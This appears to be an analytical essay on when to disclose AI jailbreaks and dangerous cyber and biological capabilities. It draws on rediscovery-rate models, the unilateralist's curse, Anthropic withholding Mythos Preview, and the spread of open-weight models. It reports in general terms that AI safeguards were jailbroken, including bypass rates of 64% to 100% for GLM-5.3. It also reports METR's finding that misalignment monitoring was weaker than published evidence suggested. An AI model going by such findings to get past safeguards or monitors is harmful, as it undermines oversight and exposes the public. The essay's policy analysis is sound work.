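| Reports privately, half found within a day | 3.6 | 364 |

For the hosted model, a short period of secrecy helps at either rate. If the fix works, publishing afterwards does little further harm to that model's safety, because no unpatched copies remain in use. The case for coordinated disclosure is therefore stronger here than for most software. But if the fix is only partial, a published method gives attackers a starting point for getting around it.

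A deadline can also pressure a hosted model's developer even when no good fix exists, because the company can restrict who uses the model or withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Publication can't prompt either step for copies that people have already downloaded.

If a jailbreak is never fixed, secrecy can reduce exposure by at most 1/λ, the average time until someone else finds it. That is about 222 days at the fast rate, and less than a day and a half if half of jailbreaks are found within a day. In the second case secrecy is worth little, but publishing a working jailbreak for a downloaded model still does not get the model fixed. The finder can warn people that the safeguards fail, and help the developer improve the next version, without publishing the method.

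Telling other developers makes a much larger difference. Suppose a jailbreak works on two companies' hosted models, and a confidentiality agreement stops the finder from telling the second company. At the fast rate, the second company's model would have 186 exposed days over a year if nobody else reported the jailbreak. If the finder told both companies on the first day and both fixed it within five days, that model would have 0.06 exposed days.

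The hardest case is a jailbreak that works on both a hosted model and a downloaded one. The finder would normally publish once the hosting company had fixed its model, but publishing would then help anyone jailbreak the downloaded model. The finder could announce the failure and the fix at that point, and keep the working method private until open models offer the same help without the jailbreak.

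## Whether the argument applies to dangerous-capability results and unreleased models

AI companies also have to decide what to do with dangerous-capability results, such as a finding that a model can break into a company's network or help someone make a biological weapon.

A company that finds a dangerous capability in its model can withhold the fact that the model has it, the details that would let others use or reproduce it, or the model itself. In April 2026 Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do, kept secret most of the flaws the model had found, and gave the model only to selected organisations. The chance that others will soon develop the same capability affects each of these decisions differently.

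### Statements, details and models

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom distinguished several kinds, including data hazards, which come from specific facts such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that can be dangerous even without the specifics, as the idea of a fission bomb was before anyone had a design. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something that people could already have known. Attackers must search among many ways to do harm for an effective one, so experts who worry publicly about viruses may shorten the search.

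The details of a dangerous capability are mainly a data hazard, while saying that it exists is an idea or attention hazard. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, made a similar point in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*. He thought a government that wanted to attack others with such a model would keep its existence secret so that nobody would look for the same flaws.

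| What the company could publish | Who gains | Whether a fix follows | How soon others could get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement | Defenders and governments, who can prepare, but also rivals and attackers | Not directly | As soon as outsiders can test a similar model |
| The details | Mostly attackers, if the company can tell defenders privately | Often for software, rarely for biology | Anywhere from hours to years |
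| The model | Defenders who lack access, and attackers | No, and nobody can recall downloaded copies | About four to seven months for cyber skills in 2026 |

Publishing a finding does less harm if others are likely to rediscover it, but that alone is not a reason to publish. The finder of a software flaw can sometimes argue that publishing it will get it fixed sooner. A company that publishes a dangerous method or releases a dangerous model usually cannot argue this, so it needs some other benefit to justify doing so.

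### The unilateralist's curse

When several parties hold the same result, any one of them can publish it. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

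Nobody in the example means any harm. Each scientist judges the value of publishing with some error, and the discovery gets out if even one judgement is too favourable. The least cautious person therefore decides for everyone. If publishing would be a mistake, and each of n holders has an independent chance p of making it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 3%, the chance is 3% for a single holder, 26% for ten and 60% for thirty.

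Easier discovery increases n, which makes a mistaken publication more likely and reduces what each careful holder achieves by withholding. Suppose four AI companies each have a dangerous model, and each would release it without safeguards at a constant rate of 5% a month. The first release comes after five months on average. If one company decides never to release, the average rises only to 6.7 months. If that company were the only holder, its decision would prevent release altogether.

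A company in this position may feel that its restraint is nearly pointless, but if all four reason that way, the model comes out sooner than any of them wanted. Bostrom and colleagues instead recommend a "principle of conformity", under which someone who could act alone should be less ready to do so than their own judgement suggests, because the people most likely to act are those who have overestimated the benefits. The holders can also discuss the decision, vote on it or leave it to an institution they all accept.

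This advice is harder to follow for a company with the first model of its kind, because it has no peers to consult. The opposite problem can also arise if any one party can block publication, because the most cautious party, or the one with the most to lose, then decides. A confidentiality agreement that requires a company's consent to publish has this effect.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

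Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Mosk notes that the launch partners were already using it in March. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explained that the company was withholding the model from the public largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, did not require the company to withhold the model.

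A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. This was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling generally, so outsiders could read about the model at length but not try it. The launch statement, which Willison quotes, said that Anthropic eventually wanted users to have models of this class, but that it first needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs and planned to test them on a less capable model.

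OpenAI set a precedent with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It released progressively larger versions over nine months because it feared misuse, such as fake news. Two graduate students published their own version of the largest model in August, before OpenAI released the original in November. Comparing GPT-2 with Anthropic's model in *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the worry about GPT-2 reasonable at the time, although the model turned out to be harmless. Anthropic had much more specific evidence of danger, since its model had already produced working exploits.

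Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the Harvard study of rediscovery, was more sceptical. His May post on Schneier on Security, *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, argued that Anthropic had to withhold the model because it was very expensive to run, and presented this as a virtue because hints of secret powers could raise the company's valuation. He added that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already public, comparable in ability.

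How close the two models were depends on the test. Mosk cites ExploitBench, which tests whether models can develop working exploits. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on it and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. The public version of GPT-5.5 also restricted risky cyber requests, although AISI jailbroke it. Anthropic may well have had commercial reasons for its decision too, but Mythos Preview's capability was real. Its lead over what a skilled attacker could already use was probably smaller than the announcement suggested.

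### How the capability spread

Anthropic gave more organisations access to Mythos Preview in May and early June. On 9 June, according to the reference site mythos.one, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same family, to the public with safeguards. Public access was interrupted for some weeks after the reported jailbreak. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as one model with different safeguards. The public version refuses high-risk cyber and life-science requests or passes them to another model, while vetted organisations get fewer restrictions.

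Meanwhile, the open-weight models of the Chinese company Z.ai were catching up. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports the excitement over Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June. A few days later, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, treated the capability as already beyond control. That was premature, given that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

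The gap narrowed much further in August with GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports scores of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and 54.4% on ExploitBench. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and 78.0%, so GLM-5.3 was about as good at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them.

The table compares GLM-5.3 with the two leading models of April. The index scores come from Epoch AI and combine several cyber tests (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

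| Model | Available in 2026 | To whom | Epoch AI's cyber index | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Selected organisations | 165 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | The public, with limits on cyber use | 162 | 40.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Around the end of August | Anyone, by download | 160 | 54.4 |

The ExploitBench scores may not be strictly comparable, because Z.ai's launch figures and Mosk's come from different reports. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some index scores are based on only a few tests.

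Z.ai also withheld its model at first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes early access for selected security partners in controlled environments, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. In a news report by Baptista and Chen, the company argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, not just a few closed developers. Many maintainers of vulnerable software were indeed outside Anthropic's programme. But while two weeks is enough time to test a model and fix some urgent flaws, it is too short to repair most of the flaws the model can find.

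*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), written for Anthropic in September, says that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. Publishing these figures is an attention hazard, because criminals can learn from them which model to download. But defenders also learn that their preparation time has ended, and criminals could easily have tested the safeguards themselves. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, although CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

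### How much time withholding buys

In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with the closed models that had led the field earlier in the year. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (released in March), which scored 157, and GPT-5.5 (released in April). The six to seven months in the title is the time from those two releases to October. GLM-5.3 had already been available for several weeks by then, so the delay between the release of a closed model and its open-weight equivalent was closer to five months.

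AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures that delay directly. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack against a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and its simulated networks had no active defenders.

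These estimates suggest that withholding a model with the best cyber skills delayed access to those skills by about half a year in 2026. The delay was at most that long for attackers who can jailbreak a closed model, and it may not be the same for the next large jump. In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan expected the computing power needed for training, along with export controls on chips, to slow others down, but would not guess for how long. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the April jump, and Z.ai came close in August.

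The earlier calculations assumed a constant rate of rediscovery. For a flaw that only the withheld model can find, the rate is close to zero until a similar model appears, and then jumps. Suppose a similar model appears after 180 days, outsiders then find a third of such flaws within 90 days, and every finder is hostile. Suppose also that the maintainer takes 90 days to fix a flaw once the company finds it. If the company finds the flaw on the first day, nobody is exposed. If it finds the flaw on day 150, users are exposed for about seven days on average. If it finds the flaw on day 180, the average exposure is 16 days, the same as if the company had never withheld the model.

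All the flaws that depend on the withheld model therefore lose their protection on the same date, even those the company has only just found. A company with a six-month lead should look for the most dangerous flaws first and start reporting early, because flaws found near the end of the lead leave little time for repairs.

Some developers used the lead time well. Mozilla, for example, found 271 flaws in Firefox with Mythos and fixed them, according to Schneier's essay. But the lead time was too short for open-source software as a whole. Nearly seven months after the announcement, most of the findings Anthropic had reported still had no known fix.

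GLM-5.3 can also turn public fixes into exploits before the fixes reach users. In an October study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it produced working one-click exploits this way for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per release.

It is harder to say how much harm the spread of these models has caused. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reconsiders the question after the PHP flaws and other serious disclosures in what some people called "Black October". Lambert's best guess was that more people and money were going into repairs, and that the strain on emergency responders looked like a sign that the system was working. The burst of disclosures is consistent with that guess, but it does not show whether attackers or defenders gained more from the models.

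### A private equities process

Buchanan called Project Glasswing one of the first attempts by a private company to build an "almost multinational" version of the US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The comparison fits because one organisation suddenly knew of thousands of flaws and had to decide who should learn of them, and when.

Anthropic, however, says that it does not want to attack anyone, so its decision is mostly about whom to protect first. As partners, it favoured firms whose products many people use and left out independent researchers. Its existing rules also barred Chinese and Russian companies, so users of those companies' products, including users outside China and Russia, got less protection.

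The government decides through a board that includes departments with conflicting interests, whereas Anthropic chose its partners itself and had a commercial stake in the programme. But outsiders can learn considerably more from Anthropic's public ledger of findings than from the government's one-page annual report.

Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, told ChinaTalk that the government's process works only when vendors fix the reported flaws urgently. He thought Anthropic's promise to report after 90 days on which flaws had been fixed would be a good test. The known fixes in open-source software suggest that Glasswing passed the flaws on but could not ensure that maintainers repaired them in time.

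### Biology and the lack of a patch

Anthropic did not withhold Mythos Preview because of biological risks. In the model's system card, the company judged that, with safeguards in place, the risk of catastrophe from the model's help with known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". It thought the risk from help with new weapons would stay low even if it released the model generally, but was substantially uncertain about this.

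Later models have moved closer to the thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as reaching the lower threshold, which covers known weapons. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 to be still below the higher threshold, which covers new weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in capability.

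The best direct evidence on novices suggests that AI help has a modest effect, at least for older models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with help from AI models or with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed a core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, and the difference was not significant.

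With so few successes in either group, the trial could not rule out a moderate effect. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026, and the trial did not test how AI affects people who already have training. The trial gives reason to doubt that a high score on a written biology test means a novice could do the work, but it does not justify assuming that current models are harmless.

If a model gives dangerous help, publishing its instructions doesn't lead to a quick fix like a WordPress update. A vaccine or treatment can take months or years to develop, and millions of people then have to receive it. A few specialists may need the details, for instance to improve screening of synthetic DNA orders, but a company can give them the details privately.

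The likelihood that others will soon reach the same capability therefore mainly sets a deadline for preparation. Suppose effective defences take 24 months to build and open-weight models catch up in seven months. Releasing the capability now would leave people exposed for 24 months, while withholding it would reduce that to 17. Withholding helps, but most of the remaining danger comes from slow preparation, and each month cut from that work would shorten the exposure by a month.

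If biology followed Epoch AI's estimate for cyber, open-weight models would match Opus 5.5 in biology around March or April 2027. AISI cautions against applying its own cyber results to other abilities. However, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology as well, in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the biology tasks that could serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. Governments would be wise to treat a match in early 2027 as a serious possibility.

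This favours publishing the statement, even though it may attract attention. Health agencies and DNA suppliers cannot prepare for a capability they have not heard of, and a company can describe the level of risk without publishing any steps of a dangerous method.

### Who sees the withheld evidence

The public has to take such a statement on trust unless someone independent can examine the evidence. In its risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would ask internal and external reviewers whether its redactions were appropriate. Outside groups, including government bodies, had also tested the model for cyber, biological and other risks before the announcement.

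METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, showed what access to withheld evidence can add. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

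After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. People who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. METR could correct that impression without revealing the examples, which is the strongest argument for showing sensitive evidence to a few outsiders.

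The companies still have some control over what these outsiders publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) gives six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) sets out agreements under which METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

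A narrow redaction does little damage if the evaluator can still say the hidden evidence changed its conclusion. A delay can do more damage. If open-weight models follow in about six months, withholding a warning for three months takes away half the time others have to prepare.

A few evaluators can check whether a company's conclusions follow from its evidence, and a security firm with early access can fix its own products. But they can't prepare on behalf of the thousands of maintainers, hospitals and suppliers who also have to get ready. These groups need to know what kind of attack to expect and roughly how long they have, but they don't need the model's most dangerous outputs.
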